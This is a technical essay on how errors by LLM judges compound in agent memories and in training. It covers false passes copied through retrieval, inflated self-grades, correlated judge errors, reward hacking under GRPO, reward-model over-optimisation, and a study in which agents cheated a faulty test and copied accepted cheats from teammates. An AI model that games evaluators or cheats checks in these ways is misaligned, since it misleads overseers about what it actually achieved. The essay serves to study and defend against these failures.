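In a retry loop, a false pass costs at most one task. In a memory, later attempts can copy it. Suppose a user asks an agent for a shop's most-searched products:

1. The agent opens the list of search terms and reports the first three without sorting the list.
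2. The judge passes the run.
3. A model writes a lesson that recommends opening the list and reporting the top entries.
4. Another user asks for the best-selling products. The program retrieves the lesson, and the agent again reports from an unsorted list.
5. The judge overlooked the missing sort the first time and probably does so again. The memory now holds two faulty lessons that seem to confirm each other.

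Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured this copying in three agents. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. This helps when the stored output is right and hurts when it is wrong.

A rough calculation shows how the damage grows. Suppose the program retrieves a faulty item for *n* later tasks, the item turns a share *d* of them from successes into failures, and the judge passes a share *a* of those failures. The item then causes *nd* failures and adds *nda* new faulty items to memory. With invented values of n = 5, d = 0.3 and a = 0.2, that is 1.5 failures and 0.3 new items, or about 2.1 failures in total once we include those caused by the new items and their successors. If the judge passed 80 percent of the failures, each faulty item would produce 1.2 more, and the errors would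 multiply until the faulty items competed for the same retrievals.

After a false fail, the model may write a warning against a method that worked. Even a correct verdict can lead to a bad lesson. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) describes agents that store a step that contributed to a failure as good practice. In one example, an agent used up its budget on an exhaustive search, which was then stored in memory as a successful search strategy.

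### Evidence that self-graded memory works

In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a memory that takes all its verdicts from the agent's own model. The model labels each episode a success or a failure, using a prompt that closely follows the one Pan and colleagues wrote for web tasks.

After each run, the model explains why it worked or, if it failed, writes down what to avoid. Each episode yields up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. The program never deletes these lessons. For a new task, it finds the most similar past request and adds the lessons from that episode to the prompt.

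The table gives success rates on WebArena and on SWE-Bench Verified, where agents fix reported problems in real software projects.

| Benchmark and model | No memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 38.8% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 57.4% |

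Lessons from failures contributed to the gain. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 39.0 percent of WebArena's shopping tasks without memory, 46.5 percent with lessons from successes only, and 49.7 percent with lessons from both successes and failures.

The judge achieved this even though it was only 72.7 percent accurate on the shopping tasks. To test how much its errors mattered, Ouyang and colleagues replaced it with simulated judges that randomly flipped the true label in a set share of cases. The agent did best with perfect labels, but its success rate was similar for any accuracy between 70 and 90 percent. They conclude that the method is robust to errors by the judge.

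Randomly flipping verdicts is a mild test, though, because it affects obvious failures as often as convincing ones. A model that has to explain why an obvious failure succeeded will probably write a lesson that the agent can recognise as useless, since the prompt asks the agent to discuss whether to use each lesson. A real judge passes failures that look like successes, and it tends to pass the same kind again. The simulation therefore shows that the memory still works despite scattered errors. The main results are better evidence for self-grading, because the agent improved there despite the real judge's errors.

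Xiong and colleagues found that the benefit depends on the task. Their agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. One agent wrote code to query health records, another predicted a car's path, and a third identified attacks on a network. All figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| What the program adds to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fixed starting examples) | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
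| Every episode | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Episodes that an LLM judge passes | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Episodes that really succeeded | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Filtering by a judge nearly doubled the success rate on health records. On driving, the agent did worse with judge filtering than if it had learned nothing, while filtering by true outcomes added about 10 points.

### How inflated scores gain influence

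Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, analyse what happens when the stored scores are too high. For a stored item *i*, let *rᵢ* be the score that a model gave it and *Uᵢ* its true value, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The *score bias* is

bᵢ = rᵢ − Uᵢ,

so a false pass with a score of 1 has a bias of 1. If a second evaluator gives the item a score *Vᵢ*, the *verifier error* is νᵢ = Vᵢ − Uᵢ.

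The bias is common. When three models graded their own answers to factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31 percent of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 41 percent and GPT-5.4-mini 54 percent. The researchers warn against ranking the models by these figures, because they did not judge the true answers the same way for all three.

An item's influence depends on how often the program retrieves it and how much the agent trusts it. An inflated score can raise either. In the first part of their theorem, the program retrieves items with a probability proportional to e^(score/T), where a lower temperature *T* favours high scores more strongly. Suppose all *R* correct items score 1 and all *W* wrong items score *b* when they should score 0. The share of retrievals that go to wrong items is then

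W·e^(b/T) / [W·e^(b/T) + R·e^(1/T)].

For a memory with 10 wrong and 90 correct items, the shares are:

| Temperature | Wrong items score 0 | Wrong items score 0.5 | Wrong items score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 6.3% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 10% |

Inflating the scores to 0.5 multiplies the share of wrong items retrieved by 1.6 at the higher temperature and by about 7 at the lower one. But the sevenfold increase adds fewer wrong items, about 13 per 1,000 retrievals compared with 24 at the higher temperature. A program that relies heavily on scores is more sensitive to inflation, but it excludes nearly all wrong items to begin with, so their share stays small even after a large increase.

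The last column shows the limiting case, in which the grader gives every wrong item full marks. Wrong items then make up 10 percent of retrievals, the same as their share of the memory. In this model, ranking by inflated scores is therefore never worse than ignoring the scores. It could be worse if the grader also marked down correct items, but the theorem's assumptions exclude that case.

The second part of the theorem covers programs that retrieve by similarity alone but show the agent each item's score. Inflating the scores doesn't change which items the program retrieves, but it may change how closely the agent follows them. For example, marking a wrong item as correct might double its influence on the agent. The theorem assumes that trust rises with the score, but only an experiment can show by how much.

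### The text-to-SQL experiment

Asadolahi and colleagues ran such an experiment on BIRD, a benchmark in which an agent translates questions into SQL, the standard database query language. For each of the 1,534 development questions, the agent retrieved the four most similar past episodes with their grades, planned, wrote a query and graded its own work. The benchmark scored the query by comparing its result with that of a reference query, which the agent never saw.

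A second version of the agent corrected the stored grades. A program lowered an episode's score from 1 to 0 if it found one of these signs of trouble:

- The query failed, timed out, or gave different results on two runs.
- The query returned nothing although the question expected an answer.
- The query filtered on a name that didn't appear in the question, which suggests that the agent had copied it from a retrieved episode.

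The agent answered 52.4 percent of the questions correctly without memory, 54.0 percent with self-graded memory and 56.9 percent with corrected grades. The last two figures are averages of two runs that used different question orders. Correcting the grades added 1.9 percentage points in one run (95 percent interval 0.2 to 3.6) and 3.9 in the other (2.1 to 5.6).

Self-graded memory therefore still helped on average, although the grader passed 76 percent of the wrong queries and these inflated grades reduced the benefit. However, the gain over no memory was only 1.6 points, or about 25 questions, and only two orderings were tested. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites evidence that the results of two memory-based methods varied widely between repeated runs and depended on task order.

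The signs of trouble missed many wrong queries, but 90 percent of the episodes they flagged were wrong, compared with about 46 percent of all episodes. Precision matters more than coverage here. If demoting a wrong item gains *g* on average and demoting a correct one loses *h*, demotion helps overall when its precision is above h / (g + h). At 90 percent precision, it helps as long as *h* is less than nine times *g*.

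The paper also argues that the errors compound, but the evidence for this is weaker. The agent failed on 32 percent of questions when none of the retrieved episodes was a false pass, and on 61 percent when all of them were. The researchers used these figures to build a model of the feedback loop. It predicted that 45 percent of the episodes marked correct would be wrong, compared with the 42 percent observed. Without feedback, the model predicted 28 percent.

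But that last prediction assumes that the agent would fail on 32 percent of questions if its memory were clean. The questions with clean retrievals may simply have been easier, since similar questions tend to be similarly hard. (The pattern held within each of BIRD's three difficulty levels, but those are broad.) With no memory at all, the agent failed on 47.6 percent. The grader passed 76 percent of wrong queries and 90 percent of right ones, so without any feedback the wrong share would be

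(0.476 × 0.76) / (0.476 × 0.76 + 0.524 × 0.90) = 43 percent,

which is as close to the observed figure as the compounding model gets. The gain from correcting the grades is much better evidence that stored false passes do harm, because the two versions of the agent differed only in those grades.

### Does a second judge make different errors?

An obvious way to correct a memory is to have another model re-score it. Asadolahi and colleagues argue that this works only if the second evaluator's scores track the truth and its errors are independent of the first grader's. To show why, they split the verifier error into a part that repeats the score bias and a part unrelated to it: ν = βb + η. If the program moves each stored score towards the second evaluator's score by the best possible amount, the variance of the bias falls by the fraction

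(1 − β)² / [(1 − β)² + Var(η)/Var(b)].

Suppose the unrelated errors have half the variance of the bias. A fully independent evaluator (β = 0) then removes two thirds of the variance, one that repeats half of the bias removes one third, and one that repeats all of it removes none. Under the researchers' formula, a partly independent evaluator therefore still helps, although they call independence a necessary condition.

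Several evaluators were tested on 300 factual answers that Claude Haiku had graded itself. The correlation between the stored scores and the truth started at 0.22, and the last column shows how much each evaluator raised it.

| Second evaluator | Correlation with truth | Correlation of its errors with the bias | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku as a hostile critic | 0.22 | 0.36 | +0.03 |
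| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | +0.10 |
| Mean of the three GPT models | 0.20 | 0.33 | +0.05 |
| Check against retrieved documents | 0.76 | 0.05 | +0.59 |

A check with outside evidence repaired most of the damage, while a stronger model from another family and a panel both helped little. But this memory was difficult to repair, since only 15 of the 144 answers that Claude Haiku had marked correct were actually correct. Even when all three GPT models agreed, they were right only 21 percent of the time.

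The judges from another family all came from a single family, GPT-5.4, and had to assess facts from memory, whereas a judge of an agent's trajectory can usually read what the tools returned. The document check was both more independent and far more accurate than the other evaluators, so the comparison can't show which property mattered more. Some of the correlation also comes from the definitions. Because *b* and *ν* both subtract the same true value, two graders' errors would be correlated even if their scores were entirely unrelated.

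Other studies find shared errors in larger groups of models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent votes. With a correlation of 0.39, nine judges are worth 2.2. The panel was right on 72.0 percent of the items and its best member on 71.8 percent. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. A unanimous verdict was still right 90.9 percent of the time, so agreement between judges is not worthless.

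*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors correlate more strongly among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise finds that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities grow. Choosing a judge from another family should therefore help, but perhaps not by much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate at which two judges both accept a false claim as

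p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)],

where *p₁* and *p₂* are their false-pass rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If both rates are 20 percent, a correlation of 0.36 gives a joint rate of 9.8 percent, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it only to 8.2 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both false-pass rates to 15 percent reduces it to 6.8 percent.

Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open models, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the joint rate fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of classifier, the joint rate rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. A builder choosing a second judge should probably give more weight to its false-pass rate than to its family. The phone-agent tests found no systematic self-preference,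 but two judges can share a blind spot without either favouring its own family.

### Keeping the memory correctable

A program can re-score an old episode only if it has kept the evidence. ReasoningBank stores the original trajectory alongside the lessons drawn from it. If the agent changes files or accounts, the program should also check their state at the time and save the result, because the environment may change later.

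Keeping the evidence separate from the lessons also makes errors easier to remove. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that deleting a bad lesson leaves behind the trajectories the agent produced while following it, and a model may draw the same lesson from them again. Their program stores only trajectories and outcomes, writes fresh guidance for each task when needed, and discards it afterwards. Agents using it solved an average of 59.9 percent of tasks across three benchmarks and three models, compared with 53.5 percent for agents that reused trajectories directly and 49.0 percent for agents that stored lessons. The benchmarks determine success without a judge, so the comparison doesn't show how well the design works when a judge passes failed trajectories.

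Repeatedly rewriting lessons can also hurt accuracy. In one test from *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), an agent that kept revising its lessons reached 43.2 percent accuracy, while one that used the raw trajectories reached 76.6 percent.

The program can also record what happens each time the agent reuses an item and remove those that tend to precede failures, as SelfSuite does with a ledger of helpful and harmful uses. Xiong and colleagues tested a rule that deletes an item once the agent has used it several times with poor average results:

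| Source of the verdicts | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcomes | 38.9 → 42.7 | 50.9 → 51.8 | 63.3 → 67.7 |
| LLM judge | 31.4 → 32.0 | 37.0 → 34.0 | 60.7 → 53.1 |

Deleting items from memory helped all three agents when the program knew the true outcomes, but hurt two of them when the program relied on the judge. If a faulty item causes failures and the judge passes them, the item builds up a good record. A sound item can also build up a bad record if the program mostly retrieves it for hard tasks, so the fair comparison is with similar tasks attempted without it.

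Deleting too much may do more harm than deleting too little. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou gave an agent written skills for 30 AppWorld tasks. It solved 23 percent without skills, 40 percent with useful ones and 20 percent with wrong ones. Losing useful skills therefore lowers the success rate by 17 points, while removing wrong ones raises it by only 3, so a filter would help only if more than 85 percent of the skills it deleted were wrong. With so few tasks, that is only a rough guide, but it is a reason to lower an item's score before deleting it.

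When the agent produces something that can be run, such as a query or program, an execution check is a good source of new scores because it doesn't rely on a model's opinion. The judge's written explanation may still be worth keeping. When *Hippo* (2026), another memory system, replaced its judge with official success labels, the agent's success rate fell by 1.8 to 8.5 points across five WebArena sites. The labels were presumably more accurate, but the change also removed the judge's diagnoses of failures and its distinction between real successes and flukes.

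An agent that writes its own check needs particular care. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes an agent that had to build a success detector for a simulated robot task and calibrated it on 16 episodes. The detector then marked 699 episodes as successes, and 91 percent of those labels were wrong. Regularly labelling a small random sample of newly accepted episodes would expose such a failure before most of the episodes reached the memory.

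## Training and optimising against the evaluator

Training on an evaluator's verdicts, unlike storing them in a memory, changes the model itself, so it affects how the agent behaves on every later task. It also changes what the evaluator has to judge, because the agent learns to produce more of whatever earned a pass. The evaluator's error rates measured before training may therefore be wrong by the end of it.

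### Imitating accepted runs

The simplest training method is *filtered imitation*. The agent attempts many tasks, the evaluator scores the attempts, and the program discards those the evaluator rejects. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to take the actions in the remaining attempts.

The evaluator's precision is the share of the runs it passes that are worth copying. In the earlier example, where the agent succeeds on 20 percent of its tasks, filtering would raise the share of successes in the training data to 68 percent. A false fail removes only one good example, but if the evaluator rejects every run that uses a particular valid method, the agent never learns that method.

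Pan and colleagues tried filtered imitation on an emulated iOS device with CogAgent, a model trained mostly on web and Android tasks. They collected 737 trajectories from 80 training tasks, scored every step with their judge, and trained the model only on steps it judged to have made progress or completed the task. On 52 other tasks, the number of successes rose from 8 to 14, but training on all the steps raised it to 11. The judge therefore accounts for only half the gain, and a difference of three tasks could be chance.

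Their Android experiment is better evidence. Another model, Auto-UI, solved 15 of 96 test tasks before training. Averaged over three training runs, it solved 18.9 after training on unfiltered data and 26.0 after training on filtered data. These models are old, but comparing filtered with unfiltered training is still the right way to judge what an evaluator contributes.

### Reinforcement learning from verdicts

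Reinforcement learning repeats the cycle of attempting, scoring and training hundreds of times, and the updated model makes new attempts each time. Several experiments below use the algorithm *GRPO* (Group Relative Policy Optimization). In GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same task, often eight, and the evaluator scores them. To get each attempt's *advantage*, the program subtracts the group's average score from the attempt's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt in the group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from them.

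Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare passes more weight. If the evaluator accepts six of eight attempts, each accepted attempt has an advantage of about 0.5. If it accepts only one, that attempt has an advantage of about 2.5. A false pass therefore changes the model more on a hard task, where it may be the only pass in its group, than on an easy one.

### When errors are only noise

Let *y* be 1 for a real success and 0 for a failure, and let *a* and *b* again be the evaluator's false-pass and false-fail rates. Suppose first that these rates don't depend on how the agent went about the task. A success then earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − b, and a failure earns it with probability *a*, so

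expected reward = a + (1 − a − b)y.

The first term is the same for every attempt, so it cancels out when the program compares attempts. The factor 1 − *a* − *b* shrinks the difference in average reward between successes and failures. With both error rates at 20 percent, successes earn 0.8 on average and failures 0.2, a difference of 0.6 instead of 1. Successes still earn more than failures on average as long as *a* and *b* add up to less than 1.

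Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same condition for GRPO. In their model, accuracy rises when 1 − a − b is positive and falls when it is negative, and the size of 1 − a − b affects only the speed. They found the same pattern when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems and flipped some of the rewards at random.

The model also predicts that false fails slow the final stage of training, when nearly every attempt is right and most rejections are false fails. Over *t* training steps, the share of wrong solutions eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² if the evaluator never rejects a right solution, but only 1/t if it does. In theory, training eventually reaches the same accuracy either way, but a team with a fixed budget may stop well before that. The model being trained must also solve the task occasionally at the start, or there are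 no successes to reinforce.

### When training favours a shortcut

The result changes when the false-pass rate depends on the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent can use an honest strategy that succeeds 50 percent of the time or a shortcut that succeeds 10 percent of the time. The judge accepts 90 percent of real successes, whichever strategy produced them. It accepts only 5 percent of the honest strategy's failures but 70 percent of the shortcut's, perhaps because the shortcut produces a convincing report. The expected rewards are

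honest: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475

shortcut: 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.72.

Training therefore favours the strategy that succeeds a fifth as often. This is *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward by exploiting flaws in the evaluator. The judge still accepts successes more often than failures within each strategy, so the problem appears only when training compares the two strategies.

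A test before training could easily miss this. If 5 percent of the agent's initial attempts use the shortcut, the judge's overall false-pass rate is about 11 percent and its false-fail rate is 10 percent. Both rates would look good in most of the studies described earlier. The table shows what happens as the agent uses the shortcut more often.

| Attempts using the shortcut | Judge's pass rate | Real success rate | False-pass rate |
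|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 48% | 11% |
| 25% | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| 50% | 60% | 30% | 47% |
| 100% | 72% | 10% | 70% |

A team that watched only the judge's pass rate would see steady improvement. Even an imperfect judge would reward the honest strategy more than the shortcut if it accepted fewer than about 43 percent of the shortcut's failures.

Filtered imitation also makes the shortcut more common, but more slowly. After one round, the shortcut makes up 7.4 percent of the accepted runs. If the retrained agent reproduced the mix of accepted runs exactly in each round, the shortcut would make up about half of all attempts after seven rounds.

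### Which flaw a policy exploits first

An agent can't learn a shortcut it never tries. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predict which of a judge's flaws training will exploit from a pattern's *exposure*. Exposure is how often the starting policy produces the pattern multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with a language-model judge as the only source of reward. They tracked 14 kinds of empty or irrelevant answer that some judges mark as correct. The model gave such answers on its own only 19 times in nearly 175,000 responses, and in three control runs it did not learn to exploit the judge. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the model to produce these answers before starting reinforcement learning.

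The model then exploited the judge in 12 of 33 runs, and the pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12. The judge's false-pass rate alone would have predicted 6 of them, and the pattern's initial frequency alone would have predicted 2. The controls are reassuring for this small model over 300 training steps, but results could differ in a longer run or with a model that already produces such answers.

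High accuracy on ordinary answers did not prevent judges from being exploited. Two related judges scored attempts from the same starting models. The judge with 97.9 percent accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the judge with 93.3 percent accuracy was exploited in only one. The more accurate judge had higher false-pass rates on the planted patterns, which an accuracy test on ordinary answers barely covers.

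Exploitation happened only on hard problems, where a wrongly accepted answer was often the only one in its group to receive a reward. This is a problem for builders because agents have the most to learn from hard tasks. Fixing a single flaw may not help for long. In four repeat runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one of the patterns, and the model went on to exploit another.

### Training a phone agent on four evaluators

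Wang and colleagues tested how the choice of evaluator affects an agent that carries out long tasks. They used GRPO to train UI-TARS-7B-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that operates phones, on 553 variations of easy AndroidWorld tasks. They varied only the source of the reward, which was either the benchmark's built-in checker or their simple judge running on one of three models. The accuracy column shows how often each evaluator agreed with human labels on AndroidWorld runs, and the other columns show the trained agents' success rates.

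| Source of reward | Evaluator's accuracy | Easy tasks, best checkpoint | All 116 tasks, best checkpoint | All 116 tasks, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| Judge on GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| Judge on GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Judge on Qwen2.5-VL | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

The more accurate evaluators produced better agents, but the lead of the agent trained on the checker is hard to interpret because the same checker scored all the agents at the end. The checker rejects some valid runs, and an agent trained on it could learn to finish tasks in the form it accepts. Wang and colleagues therefore call that agent's result an upper bound. Human labels on the final runs would show how much of the lead comes from completing more tasks correctly.

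The differences between the three judges are less certain. The reported computing time implies one training run per source of reward, and the three random seeds varied only the test tasks. Each success rate on the full suite comes from 348 attempts, so a difference of two or three points could easily be chance. The GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL judges were equally accurate, but precision was 93.7 percent for GPT-5.2 and 80.2 percent for Qwen2.5-VL. The agent trained with the more precise judge scored 2.7 points higher on the easy tasks at its best checkpoint, which fits the idea that false passes do more harm in training than false failures. But the two agents tied on the full suite at the end of training, and Wang and colleagues treat the result as only suggestive.

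Wang and colleagues do not report the agent's score before training, which is the biggest gap in their experiment. *UI-TARS* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, reports 33.0 percent on AndroidWorld. *AndroidFlux* (2026), a study of how phone agents recover from errors, measured the same model twice on all 116 tasks and got 25.0 and 26.7 percent. If the lower figures are right for Wang and colleagues' setup, training with the checker added about 10 points, training with the GPT-5-mini judge added about 4, and training with the other two judges added almost nothing by the end of training. If 33.0 percent is right, training with any of the three judges made the agent worse. The setups differ, so neither comparison is reliable, but the experiment can't show that training on an LLM judge improved this agent.

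### Optimising too far

A reward that is useful at first can become harmful if training continues long enough. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with *reward models*, which are language models trained on comparisons between answers to predict which one people would prefer. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They treated its scores as the truth, used it to label the training data for smaller "proxy" models, and then optimised answers against the proxies.

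The proxy's score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. *Over-optimisation* is the part of the process after that peak. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised model's outputs have moved from the original model's. The true score, measured as a gain over the original model, followed

choosing the best of *n* answers: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

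where α and β are constants fitted to the data. By these formulas, choosing the best answer loses its entire gain at twice the distance where the true score peaks, and reinforcement learning does so at about 2.7 times that distance. The first method involves no training at all, so an agent that makes many attempts and submits the one its judge scores highest could have the same problem.

Gao and colleagues point out that independent noise with a normal distribution, or small enough noise, can't explain the fall in the true score. With such noise, optimisation would partly select answers that the proxy overrates by chance, so the true score would rise less than the proxy's, but it would still rise. They attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy trained on data in which longer answers are better may keep rewarding length after it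 has stopped helping.

Larger proxies and more training data improved true scores. A penalty for moving away from the original model, which many training programs include, did not improve them. It had the same effect as stopping training earlier, although the researchers warn that this may depend on the training settings.

These experiments used GPT-3 models, but newer work finds the same pattern. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter model as the ground truth and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. Its fitted law accounts for how much data the proxy was trained on and explains 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results.

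Judges that reason before scoring may be harder to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with non-reasoning judges showed severe reward hacking when a separate, larger judge scored them. With reasoning judges, scores from both the training judge and the larger judge rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which the researchers take as a sign that the policies had discovered effective strategies for earning reward. The policies could have learned to give better answers or to produce something that both judges overrate. Because the larger judge is also a language model, only human ratings or another independent check could settle which.

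### Inflated scores without training

An agent can also over-optimise within a single conversation. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024; a different Pan from the phone and web studies), one copy of a model scored each of 23 college application essays and gave feedback, and another copy rewrote the essay, for five rounds. Human annotators scored the essays with the same rubric, without seeing the conversation.

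When GPT-3.5 both revised and judged the essays, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. People agreed with the judge that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but not that depth, detail or style did. The same model gave scores close to the human ones when it judged each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, so the inflation came from the repeated exchange rather than from using a language model as a judge.

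The gap between the judge's scores and the humans' scores was clear when the judge and the writer saw the same number of earlier rounds, and not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. It was also smaller with GPT-4 than with the other model. Both models are very old now, but the remedy requires little extra work. A retry loop can have a new copy of the judge, with no record of earlier attempts or feedback, score the final attempt.

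### Cheating that spreads through accepted work

Agents that share their work can learn a shortcut from one another, again without any change to their weights. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Vaid instructed agents not to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent could submit a correct program that failed the test, report that it couldn't complete the task, or cheat to pass.

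The automatic check was a rule-based evaluator that accepted any program that passed the visible tests. On these problems, it rejected every correct program and accepted only programs that cheated. Its false-fail rate was therefore 100 percent, and 1 − a − b was negative as soon as anyone cheated.

Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33 percent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence telling the teams that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents cheated 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent when the record held only honest work.

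Catching the cheat afterwards helped only partly. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. They could still learn from the record how to pass the test, whatever the label on the cheat. A warning in the team chat worked much better if the system had not yet accepted a cheat. After the same warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent when it was marked as accepted.

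Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on a new problem in the same conversation (70 percent, against 32 percent for agents that had seen an empty record). When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent, so most of the effect disappeared without the earlier conversation.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and all of them used programming problems with a faulty test. Other models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. It is still unknown whether accepted cheats have lasting effects when they enter a shared memory or a training set. A builder who collects training data from a team of agents has good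 reason to run hidden tests before marking any work as accepted, as Vaid recommends.

### Keeping a second evaluator out of training

A high training score can't show whether an agent has improved or has learned to exploit the evaluator. To tell the difference, a builder needs a second evaluator whose judgments are never used as rewards. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), for example, compares judges as sources of reward for open-ended answers, then scores the trained models with a stronger model used only for evaluation.

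Testing a policy on new tasks is not enough to rule out exploitation of the judge if the same judge scores those tasks. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), rewards on held-out examples rose along with the training rewards, and the same judge scored both. The rise is evidence that the model's new behaviour carries over to other questions, but a policy that had learned to exploit the judge would produce the same curves. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet compared the judge with human raters or other judges.

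The second evaluator should preferably be a different kind from the first, since language models share many errors even across families. If an LLM judge provides the reward, the second evaluator could be a set of state checks, which are feasible to write for a hundred representative tasks even when they aren't for every training task. If hand-written rules provide the reward, people or an LLM judge could read the trajectories for steps the rules don't cover. The builder should also not use the final test to choose the best checkpoint, because that is a mild form of optimising against it.

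Following Lyu and colleagues, the builder can do some of this work before training by sampling several thousand attempts from the starting agent, looking for groups of failures that the judge accepts unusually often, and multiplying each group's frequency by its false-pass rate. In the invented example, this would show that a strategy used in only 5 percent of attempts produces more than half of the false passes.

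### Fresh labels after each round

The evaluator's error rates need measuring again as the agent changes. After each round of training, people or a trusted check can label a new random sample of attempts. In the example, the false-pass rate rises from 11 to 29 percent by the time the agent uses the shortcut in a quarter of attempts. A sample with 100 labelled failures would usually reveal this increase.

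The builder can also use the new labels to retrain or revise the evaluator. Gao and colleagues work out the likely benefit for reward models. If the builder retrains the proxy at *k* equally spaced stages, their formula predicts that the final true score rises by

βd log k.

This follows from assuming that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up. It also implies that the agent can move *k* times as far before the true score peaks. That can't be true for large *k*, and the researchers say the formula must stop holding at some point. They did not run the experiment. Retraining helps only by showing the evaluator the new kinds of answer the agent has started to produce, so it leaves the loss from ordinary noise unchanged.

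New labels must come from outside the training loop. If the judge labels the data for its own update, it will approve the shortcut again and become more confident in doing so. The builder should also keep the second evaluator fixed during training, or rescore old checkpoints after changing it, so that scores from different rounds remain comparable.

### When to stop

At each checkpoint, both evaluators can score the same attempts at a fixed set of tasks that the agent doesn't train on. Some difference between their pass rates is normal, so the builder needs to know how it should change. If *s* is the real success rate and the training evaluator's error rates are constant, then

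pass rate − success rate = a − (a + b)s.

This difference should fall as the agent improves. If it grows while the training evaluator's pass rate is rising, the error rates have changed, and the agent may have found something the evaluator overrates. In the invented example, the difference grows from 1 point to 14 points when a quarter of attempts use the shortcut.

The success rate in this formula has to come from the second evaluator, corrected for its own known errors. With 300 tasks and a success rate around 40 percent, the margin of error is about 5 or 6 points, so a single bad checkpoint isn't enough reason to stop. A workable rule is to stop when the training evaluator's score has risen over two checkpoints in a row while the second evaluator's has stayed flat or fallen. The builder then returns to the last checkpoint before the scores diverged and reads the runs on which the evaluators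 disagree to find which flaw to fix. Both evaluators should keep running when training resumes, because the agent may start exploiting another flaw.
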